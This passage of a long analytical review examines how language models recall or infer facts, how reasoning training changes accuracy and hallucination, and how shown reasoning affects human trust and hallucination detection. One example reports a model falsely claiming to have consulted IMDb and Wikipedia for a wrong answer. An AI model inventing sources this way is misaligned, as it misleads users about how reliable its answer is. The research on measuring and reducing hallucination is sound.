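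The choice of prompts is a more awkward problem for telling recall from inference. Hochman and colleagues took 2,000 CounterFact items per model and kept only those that the model answered correctly. Earlier studies had chosen their items the same way, and GPT-2 XL could have answered many of those from cues. In Hochman and colleagues' own example, "Angela Merkel" is a German-looking name, so a model could answer "German" from what it has stored about the former chancellor or from the name alone. Two paths to the same answer might therefore both be recall, or one might be inference. Nobody has checked, but the PrISM items would make it possible, since a second path that exists only when a name gives the answer away would probably not be recall.

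A model may also combine several routes to an answer. *Summing Up the Facts* reports four independent mechanisms behind completions such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". Each adds some support for the right answer, and one alone may not be enough. In a case like Lindgren's, her stored birthplace and her Swedish name could both raise the probability of "Sweden". The answer could not then be attributed to just one of them.

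### What a decisive test would need

A decisive test would have to keep the subject's fame, the cue and the answer the same, and change only whether the model has stored the fact. This is possible with invented people but hardly possible with real ones, because the birthplace of anyone famous enough for a model to know well is usually widely published online.

Suppose researchers add 2,000 invented people with Swedish names to a model's training text and write about all of them equally often, describing their jobs, families and hobbies. The text also gives birthplaces for 1,000 of them, 800 in Sweden and 200 in Finland, but never for the other 1,000. After training, the model should answer "Sweden" for most people in both groups. It can recall the answer for the first group but has to infer it for the second. If a detector can distinguish the "Sweden" answers in one group from those in the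 other, the difference cannot be due to the people's names or how familiar the model is with them.

The 200 people born in Finland show whether the model has stored birthplaces at all, but not whether it uses them for the other 800, because it could store a Swedish birthplace and still infer the answer from the name. The researchers would therefore also have to intervene, for example by weakening whatever in the hidden state marks a name as Swedish and adding what marks a name as Korean, much as the earlier experiment replaced Texas with California. An inferred answer should then change to South Korea, while a recalled one should remain Sweden. An answer that rests on both should lose some of its probability, so the test would have to measure how much each contributes rather than classify answers as one or the other. It would also have to cover all the layers, or the model could recover the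 answer by another path.

A detector that passed would still need to work on other relations, such as occupations, and on facts from ordinary training. The failed attempts to make models combine invented facts suggest that facts researchers add late in training can behave differently from facts that appeared in many contexts. Researchers could best carry out this final step on a model whose full training text is searchable, so that they could check whether the text ever stated a particular birthplace.

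The models would also have to be allowed to reason before answering. The main experiments with PrISM and on associated hallucinations used small models, with at most 13 billion parameters, that answered immediately. If a model writes early in its chain of thought that Jansson was born in Stockholm, a detector applied only to the final answer would detect the model copying from its own text. The detector would have to be applied at the point where the model first wrote "Stockholm".

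## Whether reasoning makes factual answers more accurate

A model can become more accurate and hallucinate more at the same time, which partly explains why published results on reasoning and factual accuracy seem to contradict each other. DeepSeek reported that reasoning training improved its R1 model's score on SimpleQA, the set of hard factual questions. OpenAI reported that its reasoning model o3 hallucinated more than the older o1. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tries to explain the difference.

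### Right, wrong and declined

Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions, and either may decline by writing something like "I don't know".

| | Cautious model | Bold model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 40 | 50 |
| Wrong | 20 | 45 |
| Declined | 40 | 5 |
| Right, as a share of questions attempted | 67% | 53% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 33% | 90% |
| Score if each wrong answer costs a point | 20 | 5 |

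The bold model is more accurate but also hallucinates more, so it will look clearly better if a study reports only accuracy and clearly worse if it reports only hallucinations. Studies also define "hallucination rate" differently. Some divide wrong answers by all questions (20 and 45 per cent here), which this section calls the error rate. Others divide them by the questions the model did not answer correctly (33 and 90 per cent).

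The two models might have stored the same facts. If the cautious model attempted 35 of the questions it now declines and got 10 of them right, its results would match the bold model's. A rise in accuracy is therefore weak evidence of better recall unless we also know how the number of errors changed.

The bold model is realistic. Aigazine, a news site, reports that GPT-5.4 had an accuracy of roughly 50 per cent and a hallucination rate close to 89 per cent on AA-Omniscience, a test that covers many subjects. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, so GPT-5.4 answered about 45 questions in 100 wrongly and declined only 5 or 6.

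### From o1 to o3

Much of the concern about reasoning and hallucination goes back to April 2025, when OpenAI (2025) published the system card for o3 and o4-mini, which reports how it tested the models. One of the tests, PersonQA, asks for publicly available facts about people. The table gives the results in per cent. The "declined" figures are 100 minus OpenAI's two rates, assuming both rates cover all the questions.

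| Model | PersonQA: right | Wrong | Declined | SimpleQA: right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47 | 16 | 37 | 47 | 44 | 9 |
| o3 | 59 | 33 | 8 | 49 | 51 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 36 | 48 | 16 | 20 | 79 | 1 |

On PersonQA, o3's error rate was twice o1's, but o3 also got more questions right. OpenAI said that o3 makes more claims overall, both true and false, and that the cause needed more research. The scores imply that o3 attempted 29 more questions in every 100 than o1. If the two models did equally well on the questions o1 attempted, o3 got 12 of the extra 29 right, or 41 per cent. o1 was right on 75 per cent of the questions it attempted, so it seems to have declined questions it was more likely to get wrong.

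These figures cannot show whether reasoning causes hallucination, because o1 is a reasoning model too. OpenAI attributes o4-mini's poor results to its smaller size.

### How developers train a model to reason

A better comparison is between a reasoning model and the model its developer started from. Yao and colleagues made 12 such comparisons, as closely as the available models allowed, and grouped them by training method. Some developers first train a model on long worked examples of reasoning, then use reinforcement learning, mostly on mathematics and code. Others use only reinforcement learning, or only worked examples, which usually come from a stronger reasoning model. The table shows accuracy, in per cent, before and after this training for half of the models.

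| Training | Reasoning model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| Examples, then reinforcement learning | Qwen3-32B | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| Reinforcement learning only | DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
| Examples only | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
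| Examples only | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |

All four models with the full training improved on both sets. The other eight lost accuracy on average. Qwen3-32B provides the cleanest comparison because the same model was tested with thinking on and off.

Some of the losses have little to do with facts. DeepMath-Zero, another model trained by reinforcement learning alone, went round in circles in 17.8 per cent of its wrong answers on SimpleQA, and in 4.6 per cent its final answer did not match its reasoning. A model trained on R1's examples reasoned that Freddie Keppard founded the Red Hot Peppers, a jazz band, and then answered "Fred Hager". (The founder was Jelly Roll Morton, although the paper lists Keppard as the correct answer.)

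Despite its title, the study measures accuracy rather than hallucination, so a model that declines to answer scores the same as one that invents an answer. Yao and colleagues also trained probes to predict from the models' hidden states whether they would answer correctly, and conclude that the weaker training methods destroy the information needed to predict this. That conclusion is doubtful because nine of the ten probe accuracies they report are identical to the models' own TriviaQA scores. A probe that always predicted "correct" would produce the same numbers, whatever the hidden states contained.

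*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) also compared DeepSeek-R1 with its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3, using different tests, and found that R1 hallucinated much more. One of the tests, HaluEval, gives the model a question with two candidate answers to judge, so it tests whether the model can recognise a false answer rather than whether it produces one. The researchers then examined 200 questions that V3 got right and R1 got wrong, and traced most of R1's errors to faulty reasoning steps. That sample leaves out every question on which reasoning corrected one of V3's mistakes, so it cannot show whether reasoning does more harm than good.

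*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes from several studies that reasoning models can do better on complex tasks but hallucinate more on simple factual ones. Results from Yao and colleagues suggest that this depends heavily on how the models are trained.

### A little thinking and a lot

In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) counted right, wrong and declined answers separately. They tested 14 reasoning models without web search and told most of them to answer only when sure. For six models, they also compared a modest amount of thinking with none or almost none. The table gives the SimpleQA results as percentages, first with thinking off and then with it on.

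| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 → 41.4 | 24.5 → 14.9 | 55.4 → 43.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0 → 22.1 | 82.4 → 40.6 | 2.6 → 37.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 → 22.4 | 29.1 → 48.1 | 58.3 → 29.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 → 25.9 | 37.5 → 46.3 | 39.5 → 27.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8 → 3.3 | 77.1 → 30.0 | 19.1 → 66.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0 → 3.4 | 48.6 → 33.1 | 47.4 → 63.5 |

With thinking, GPT-5 got twice as many questions right and fewer wrong, as one would expect if thinking improved its recall. Gemini 2.5 Flash also got more right, but mainly because it attempted more questions. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted was 30 per cent without thinking and 32 per cent with it. The Qwen models got slightly fewer right with thinking, but they also got fewer wrong because they declined to answer far more often.

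On FRAMES, where many questions are multi-hop (such as which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died), thinking raised the accuracy of all six models, by between 2.4 and 50.3 points. Larger gains on such questions fit the view that reasoning helps models combine facts. But GPT-5, which gained 50.3 points, declined to answer 75 per cent of the questions with thinking off, so part of its gain may come from answering more often.

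Longer reasoning improved accuracy much less. o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low effort, but its accuracy hardly changed. Gemini 2.5 gained over 6 points on SimpleQA when its reasoning limit rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but the lower limit had often cut its reasoning off before it finished. Raising the limit to 2,048 tokens brought no further gain.

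Errors often increased with longer thinking. On SimpleQA, they rose by 9 points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, over 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b. Of gpt-oss-20b's new errors, 95 per cent were on questions it had declined to answer at low reasoning effort. Grok-3 mini made 4.4 points fewer errors, but in 93.1 per cent of the cases where an error disappeared, it had declined to answer instead of giving the correct answer. Extra thinking mostly changed how willing these models were to answer.

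Zhao and colleagues also see signs of confirmation bias. In one chain of thought, gpt-oss-20b goes from "maybe in 2005" to "fairly sure it's 2005" about the date of an honour, which is the wrong year. In between, the model mentions a CV and a list of fellows that it could not look up. Counted in tokens, wrong answers first appear roughly three times later at high effort than at low effort. Zhao and colleagues say they appear earlier, 17.2 per cent of the way through the chain compared with 45.7 per cent, but this is misleading because the chains at high effort were more than eight times as long.

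Error rates also depend heavily on the instructions. When Zhao and colleagues removed the advice to answer only when sure, Qwen3-8B's error rate on SimpleQA rose above 90 per cent. With that advice, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined over 80 per cent of the questions, so the researchers used other prompts for those two. Their error rates are therefore not comparable with those of the other models, and Sonnet 4's prompt also differed between the runs with and without thinking.

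Asking the same question several times reduced errors more reliably. Taking the most common of 15 answers lowered GPT-5 mini's error rate by 8 points. Again, in about three-quarters of the cases where an error disappeared on SimpleQA, the model had declined to answer.

### A limit on what thinking can add

The paper gives a mathematical reason why the gains should run out. A model that thinks without looking anything up only reworks what its weights contain, so thinking cannot add information about the answer. Suppose a question has $m$ equally likely answers, and the weights hold an amount of information $I$ about which one is correct. However long the model thinks,

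$$\Pr(\text{not right}) \geq 1 - \frac{I + \ln 2}{\ln m}.$$

With 1,000 possible answers and nothing stored, $I$ is zero and the model must fail at least 90 per cent of the time. (A blind guess would fail 99.9 per cent of the time, so the limit is a loose one.)

The argument is sound, but it does not count against the recall view. If the weights contain a fact that the model cannot easily reach, $I$ is large and the formula allows a large improvement. Zhao and colleagues accept this, and suggest that a short chain of thought may be enough to retrieve most of what can be retrieved. Their proof also assumes that every answer is arbitrary, which rules out plausible inference. Under that assumption, a Swedish-sounding name would give no hint about a birthplace.

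### Models of 2026

The same pattern appears in newer models. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.1 declines closed-book factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gives both more right and more wrong answers. Its net score is slightly lower than Mythos 5's, by less than the margin of error, and higher than any other Claude model's. Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 are both reasoning models, so this comparison has the same limitation as the one between o1 and o3.

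OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test based on ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error. Astra made substantially fewer errors than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement was greatest at settings that allow little reasoning, which suggests that Astra relies less than Sol on long chains of thought to get facts right. However, both of OpenAI's measures count only errors, so a model could also improve its score by making fewer claims.

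Thinking is always on in some current models, so researchers cannot make the cleanest comparison, between answers with thinking and answers without it. claudekit, a site that follows changes to Claude, notes that users of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 can set the model's effort level but cannot disable thinking. Researchers can still compare more thinking with less in these models, the kind of comparison in which Zhao and colleagues found little benefit.

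### False statements on the way to a right answer

Reasoning can also affect later answers if developers use it in training. They usually reward a model only for its final answer. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes that Mount Everest is in Arizona, corrects itself, and ends with the right answer, "Mount Everest". The reward makes the whole chain of thought more likely in future, including the sentence about Arizona.

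They tested this on six open models from the Qwen and Olmo families, the largest with 30 billion parameters. One set of questions came from TriviaQA. The other came from QuALITY, a collection of stories and articles that the models first had to learn in additional training. For each training question, the model wrote eight chains of thought with answers. The training method, called GRPO, then compared each chain's reward with those of the other seven:

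$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}.$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for chain $i$, and $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of all eight rewards. Training makes chains with a positive $A_i$ more likely and chains with a negative one less likely. Apart from a small reward for correct formatting, a chain earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If half of the chains end in the right answer, each of those has $A_i = 1$. If only one does, that chain has $A_i \approx 2.6$, so training reinforces everything in it much more strongly.

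The researchers used another model, GPT-4.1-mini, to find a false statement in one right-answer chain for each question, checking it against the story or the web. GPT-4.1-mini then turned the statement into a multiple-choice question, such as where Mount Everest is, with the false answer among four options. The model in training answered these questions at the start and at eight later checkpoints. The memorisation score compares its choices before and after the reward:

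$$m(h) = \frac{1}{T-p}\sum_{j=p+1}^{T} a(M_j,h) - a(M_p,h).$$

In this formula, $h$ is the false statement, $M_p$ is the last checkpoint before the reward, and $T$ is the number of the final checkpoint. The value of $a$ is 1 if the model at that checkpoint picks the false statement and 0 otherwise. If a model rejects "Arizona" before the reward and picks it at three of the four checkpoints afterwards, the score is 0.75. The table gives averages over the six models, in percentage points.

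| Source of the false statement | QuALITY | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Chains with right answers, used in training | 5.66 | 4.01 |
| Chains on questions kept out of training | 0.47 | −0.13 |
| Chains with wrong answers, used in training | −0.17 | −1.98 |

Over both sets, the models picked rewarded false statements 4.83 points more often after training, and unrewarded ones 0.17 points more often. If merely writing a false statement during training made a model remember it, the score for chains with wrong answers (bottom row) should also be positive. PPO, another reinforcement-learning method, gave much the same scores as GRPO. The models generally still picked the false statements after a second pass through the training questions.

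Correcting a false statement later in the same chain did not help. On TriviaQA, the score averaged about 3.8 points for statements the model retracted and 3.9 for the others, and the difference was not statistically significant for any model. An author checked the labels by hand and found them correct for 87 per cent of retracted statements and 91 per cent of the others. Errors at that rate would shrink a real difference by only about a fifth.

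Memorisation was generally strongest for the hardest questions, where few of the eight chains reached the right answer, which fits the formula for $A_i$. This is unfortunate because a model is likely to make the most false statements about the subjects it knows least about.

The models also rejected the falsehoods less often. When the researchers replaced one of the options with "None of the above", the models chose it less often after the reward, by an average of 7.23 points. For questions kept out of training, the average change was 0.07 points. In a sample of 200 TriviaQA questions, 39 included the true answer among the options. At the start, the true answer was chosen in 27 of these and the false statement in 8. After one pass through the training questions, the true answer was chosen in 15 and the false statement in 14.

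In 200 chains from each model that ended in the right answer, between 27 and 55 per cent of the sentences contained a false statement. But the models' answers to new questions improved over two passes, by an average of 3.22 points on TriviaQA and 8.93 on QuALITY, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would miss the false statements. Ma and Hewitt's training also rewarded only the final answer, so it may have had the same hidden problem.

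Picking "Arizona" from a multiple-choice list is much easier than writing it unprompted, and Atmakuru and Goyal warn against treating the two as equivalent. They also measured the probability that the model would generate each false statement when given the original question. This probability jumped right after the reward, but only for trained questions. This measure is closer to ordinary use, but it does not show how many false answers a user would see.

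Even before the reward, the models picked the false statement 35 to 48 per cent of the time on TriviaQA and 61 to 80 per cent on QuALITY, compared with 25 per cent by chance. Training therefore mostly strengthened guesses they already tended to make. In this way, a model can learn a plausible but false inference from its own text, and the inference can become something close to a memory.

It is uncertain whether the largest models learn their own falsehoods to the same extent. Atmakuru and Goyal argue that leading developers train their models in broadly similar ways, but a bigger model may make fewer false statements to begin with, and a developer could check the reasoning before rewarding it.

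### What thinking should do to exceptions

Thinking can raise a model's overall score by improving recall or by making the model guess more often. Accuracy on exceptions, the questions that a rule of thumb gets wrong, can separate the two. Suppose the rule gives the right answer to 80 of 100 questions. Without thinking, the model recalls the fact 50 per cent of the time, applies the rule 30 per cent of the time and otherwise declines to answer, in the same proportions for regular cases and exceptions. The table shows how accuracy would change if thinking altered the model's behaviour on one question in ten.

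| Effect of thinking | Regular cases | Exceptions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 80% | 50% | 74% |
| Recalls the fact instead of declining | 90% | 60% | 84% |
| Applies the rule instead of declining | 90% | 50% | 82% |
| Recalls the fact instead of applying the rule | 80% | 60% | 76% |
| Applies the rule instead of recalling the fact | 80% | 40% | 72% |

The overall score would be almost the same whether thinking replaced refusals with recall (84 per cent) or with rule-based guesses (82 per cent). On exceptions to the rule, recall would raise accuracy by 10 points. Guessing would not raise it at all, and would increase the error rate from 30 to 40 per cent because the model would give wrong answers where it used to refuse. For example, it would answer "Sweden" for Tove Jansson instead of saying that it did not know. If thinking only justified an answer the model had already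 chosen, neither column should change.

Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Yao and colleagues report regular cases and exceptions separately. The studies that support the recall view deliberately left out facts that are easy to guess, so they have few regular cases to compare.

SimpleQA is a rough substitute. It consists of questions that GPT-4 tended to get wrong, so it probably contains more than its share of questions whose plausible answer is false. Thinking doubled GPT-5's accuracy on SimpleQA and also reduced its errors, which rules of thumb would explain poorly. With thinking, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 attempted many more questions and got most of the additional ones wrong, which looks more like plausible inference. But many SimpleQA questions are hard only because they are obscure, and the dataset does not mark the questions whose plausible answer is false.

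A proper test could be fairly small. With 400 exceptions and 400 regular cases, matched for how famous their subjects are, the standard error of each accuracy figure would be at most 2.5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a 10-point change. The researchers would have to record refusals as well as errors, and use a model whose reasoning they can switch off.

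## How far to trust a factual answer that comes with reasoning

Someone who asks a model where Tove Jansson was born sees one answer and perhaps some reasoning, but not the model's hidden states or the answers it would give on a hundred other attempts. The reasoning is useful if it helps them tell right answers from wrong ones, not if it only makes them trust every answer a little more.

### What explanations do to readers

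Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people a model's answer with an explanation and asked how likely the answer was to be right. In the first experiment, 122 people each judged 40 answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o. They rated a right answer above a wrong one about 59 or 60 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The models' own probabilities ranked the right answer higher 75 to 78 per cent of the time. Those probabilities therefore contained information about which answers were doubtful, but readers got very little of it from the answers and explanations.

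A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the length and wording of the explanations. Long explanations made people more confident than short ones, and short ones made them more confident than a bare statement that the model was or wasn't sure. But the long explanations did not help people spot wrong answers (54 per cent on the same measure, against 57 for the bare statements). When the researchers kept only the explanations that began "I am not sure" for a low model probability and "I am sure" for a high one, people's ratings more closely matched whether the answers were correct.

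In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight hard factual questions each, with answers from an imaginary model called Theta that was right half the time. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to sources, and some with both. The table shows the percentage of people's final answers that were correct. The last column is the average of the other two.

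| What people saw | Theta right | Theta wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2 | 21.8 | 44.5 |
| Explanation | 78.2 | 17.2 | 47.7 |
| Sources | 73.4 | 31.8 | 52.6 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9 | 23.1 | 51.5 |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them agree more often when it was right and less often when it was wrong. Explanations still raised people's average accuracy slightly, partly because people already accepted 78 per cent of the wrong answers without an explanation, which left little room for that share to rise.

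The explanations were justifications by design. The researchers told ChatGPT which answer to defend and asked it why that answer was correct. They had also chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, so the wrong answer often looked more plausible than the right one. One question was a true exception to a rule: whether all mammals except the platypus give birth to live young. (They don't, because echidnas lay eggs too.)

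Theta's wrong explanation for that question contradicted itself by answering yes and then mentioning the echidna. Three of the twelve wrong explanations had contradictions like this, and people who saw one of them answered correctly 30.3 per cent of the time, compared with 16.7 per cent for those who saw a consistent wrong explanation. With only three such questions, the difference may come from the questions themselves, but it suggests that people can use reasoning when the mistake is visible in it.

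Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested chains of thought that a model wrote before answering, unlike any of the explanations above. The model was DeepSeek-R1, and the questions were difficult exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The researchers divided 125 people into five groups, and each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong.

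| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of it | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The paper concludes that chains of thought persuade people regardless of whether the answer is right, but in its data, people who saw the full chain accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones. People accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments on both sides, but each figure rests on about 100 judgements, so a gap of seven points could easily be chance. Readers can check a physics derivation for mistakes, which is harder when the reasoning for a birthplace consists of biographical claims.

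*When the Chain Breaks* (2026) notes that products such as ChatGPT often hide the intermediate reasoning steps from users. The reasoning users do see may affect their trust even if it isn't the model's original reasoning. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), a model rewrote Gemini's reasoning as three reasons for the final decision, worded as if someone were working it out on the spot.

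### Why reasoning hides the signs of a guess

Software can use signals a reader can't see, such as the probability the model gave to its answer. Reasoning can make these signals less useful too.

Suppose a model that answers at once gives "Sweden" a probability of 0.6 for Jansson. A detector could flag that as doubtful. Now let the model reason first, and suppose it writes that she grew up in Stockholm with probability 0.6 and in Helsinki with probability 0.4. After "Stockholm" it gives Sweden 0.98, and after "Helsinki" only 0.03. The overall chance of "Sweden" has not changed:

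$$0.6 \times 0.98 + 0.4 \times 0.03 = 0.60.$$

But if the chain contains "Stockholm", a detector that measures the probability of the final answer will find 0.98. The model's uncertainty shows up earlier, in the probabilities at the point where it chose between the two cities. The final answer is so probable because it follows obviously from what the model has already written.

Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, measured how reasoning affects the detection of wrong answers in open models. On a set of school science questions, reasoning raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 90.5 to 97.7 per cent and concentrated its probabilities far more on one option. Those probabilities became less useful for detecting wrong answers, with the AUROC falling from 0.86 to 0.77. Part of that fall may be harmless, because reasoning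 may have corrected the model's lowest-confidence mistakes and left those that had high confidence from the start.

Cheng and colleagues then tried eight detectors with different models, question sets and styles of reasoning. Detection got worse with reasoning in 440 of 768 combinations, or 57 per cent. About half would get worse by chance if reasoning made no difference, so the harm is common but far from universal. They conclude that comparing repeated answers holds up best, but their counts support this only roughly. Two detectors of that kind got worse in 48 and 56 of 96 combinations, and one that has a model judge the answer against other attempts got worse in 68. A detector based on attention got worse in only 41.

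Two examples make the problem clearer. A model said the Earth is closest to the Sun "during the summer", presumably because things near a fire are hotter. The correct answer is early January. The model gave the same wrong answer after reasoning about the Earth's orbit, but the detector's score dropped from high to average. When asked for Walter Matthau's first film, a model gave a wrong title and claimed to be relying on IMDb and Wikipedia, which it had not consulted. Its stated certainty rose from 0.2 without reasoning to 1.0 with it. Repeated attempts produced the right film, *The Kentuckian*, 3 times out of 15 in one test and once out of 20 in another.

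A model's confidence becomes a less reliable sign of accuracy when the model repeats its reasoning within a single conversation. In a small experiment, *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) had a vision-language model reason and answer again with its earlier reasoning still in its context. After one round, the model's apparent confidence was close to the maximum, but its accuracy had not improved.

A detector of false answers should therefore follow the reasoning as it unfolds. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes one that does this and classifies 78 per cent of reasoning chains correctly. Such a detector may still miss false answers about well-known people, because these answers can look like recall inside the model before any reasoning begins.

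### What a reader can check

There is still a good case for showing the reasoning, because an answer alone gives readers nothing to examine. If a model answers "Sweden" to a question about a writer and cites her Swedish surname, her books in Swedish and a childhood in Stockholm, readers can check those three claims and see that the model is relying on her name.

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, found that people can use written reasoning to find errors. They planted single errors in reasoning from GPT-5 and asked 50 people to locate them. People identified the faulty step 95.5 per cent of the time with plain step-by-step reasoning, compared with 60.0 per cent with a format that went straight to the answer. They also raised fewer false alarms with the step-by-step format. The most popular format set out a plan first, but people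 located only 57.1 per cent of its errors. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), which used a different kind of task, explanations raised the accuracy of 20 volunteers by 29 per cent and their confidence by 25 per cent.

However, the errors planted in the step-by-step reasoning were all in arithmetic and logic problems, where a reader can find them by redoing the sum or comparing a step with the question. An invented childhood in Stockholm contradicts nothing in the text, so the reader has to go beyond it to catch the error. There are several ways to do this, and the table gives a rough guide to what each one catches, based on judgement rather than measurement.

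| Check | Wild guess | Rule applied to an exception | Invented premise | Falsehood learned in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask several times | Yes | No | If the invention varies | No |
| Ask in reverse | Usually | Rarely | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Check each stated fact | Only if it states facts | Not if the facts are true | Yes | With an outside source |
| Ask about exceptions | No | Often | Rarely | Rarely |
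| Look up the answer | Yes | Yes | If the answer is wrong | Yes |

Getting the same answer several times makes a wild guess very unlikely, but it is only weak evidence that the model recalled the answer rather than inferred it. Suppose the model answers "Sweden" 90 per cent of the time because of Jansson's name. Five separate attempts will all agree 59 per cent of the time. If it had stored a birthplace and gave it 97 per cent of the time, five attempts would agree 86 per cent of the time. Agreement is therefore only about one and a half times as likely with recall as with inference from the name.

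Details in the reasoning may reveal more than the answer does. If the reasoning has Jansson growing up in Stockholm in one attempt and in Gothenburg in the next, that detail is probably fabricated. A measure of how much the answers vary can miss this. *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* (2026) compared five models on chemistry tasks and found that such a measure varied little, from about 1.07 to 1.37, while the amount of fabrication differed several-fold.

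A user could check an answer about an author's birthplace by asking the question in reverse, such as which famous children's authors were born in Sweden. But a model that infers birthplaces from names will list Jansson, who was born in Finland, alongside Lindgren, and so repeat its original mistake. Failing the reverse question is also weak evidence that the first answer was wrong, because a model can store a fact and still fail to recall it in the other direction. A better check is to ask "Was Jansson born in Sweden?" and "Was Jansson born in Finland?" in separate conversations. If the model says yes to both, the wording swayed at least one answer, as it did when Gemini compared the lengths of two novels.

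A user can check each stated fact by asking about it in a new conversation, where the earlier reasoning can't influence the answer. If asked there where Jansson grew up, the model may well reply "Helsinki". *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) reports that context-dependent factual errors are very common among the hallucinations of reasoning models. But the model may infer "Stockholm" from the name again, so an encyclopedia is safer.

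If the model had left out Stockholm, its remaining claims, about the surname and the language, would both be true, but its answer would still be wrong. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 312 papers and reports, distinguishes unsupported premises from invalid inferences. Checking facts finds only the unsupported premises. Gemini 2.5 Flash got most of its hard questions wrong even when every intermediate fact was correct.

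Visible reasoning helps most when the user asks about exceptions, because it shows which rule to question. For example, the user can ask whether someone with a Swedish name who wrote in Swedish might come from a country other than Sweden. That may lead the model to Finland's Swedish-speaking minority, and then to Helsinki.

The question itself may pressure the model into changing its answer. *Geometric Parrots* (2026), a study of spatial and physical reasoning, found that repeating the same assertion three times could make a model abandon a correct answer. GPT-5.6 Luna did so often, at an adjusted rate of 61 points in one condition, while its stated confidence rose by 0.033. Asking the same question about Astrid Lindgren, who was Swedish, is therefore a useful check. If the model places her in Finland too, its changed answer about Jansson means very little.

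One search shows that Jansson was born in Helsinki. It doesn't show how the model arrived at "Sweden", but most users don't need to know that. For a single fact that is easy to find, searching is by far the best check. The other checks are for cases where a search is impractical.

People often don't check sources. In the experiment with Theta, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked gave the right answer only 37.0 per cent of the time, against 24.2 per cent for those who had links and ignored them. People chose for themselves whether to click, so clicking may not explain the whole difference. A list of sources can also reassure people who never open them. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research in which citations raised trust even when they supported the answer only weakly.

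### Training a model to stop at the edge

Developers can also reduce the need for checks by training a model to decline when it is likely to be wrong. The obvious method is to reward a right answer with 1, a refusal with 0 and a wrong answer with −1. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can fail with GRPO, a training method that compares each attempt at a question with the others in its group. If a group contains six wrong answers and two refusals, the refusals score above the group's average, so training makes them more likely. Such groups are common early in training, and the model can end up refusing every question. Every attempt in a group then gets the same reward, so the model stops learning.

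KARL sets the reward for each question by whether any attempt in the group is right. If at least one is right, a right answer scores 1, and a wrong answer or a refusal scores −1. If none is right, a refusal scores 1 and a wrong answer scores −1. To keep the model from learning to refuse too soon, the first stage of training uses a simpler reward on half of the questions, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, in per cent.

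| Method | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, of those attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 38.7 | 55.3 | 6.0 | 41 |
| Reward for right answers only | 56.3 | 43.7 | 0.0 | 56 |
| Fixed reward of 1, 0 or −1 | 34.9 | 11.5 | 53.6 | 75 |
| KARL | 42.7 | 16.7 | 40.6 | 72 |

KARL cut wrong answers by more than two-thirds compared with instructions alone, and slightly increased correct ones. On TriviaQA, which it had not trained on, wrong answers fell from 27.1 to 8.6 per cent, but correct answers also fell, from 71.6 to 67.9 per cent. A second model, Qwen 2.5 7B, improved less.

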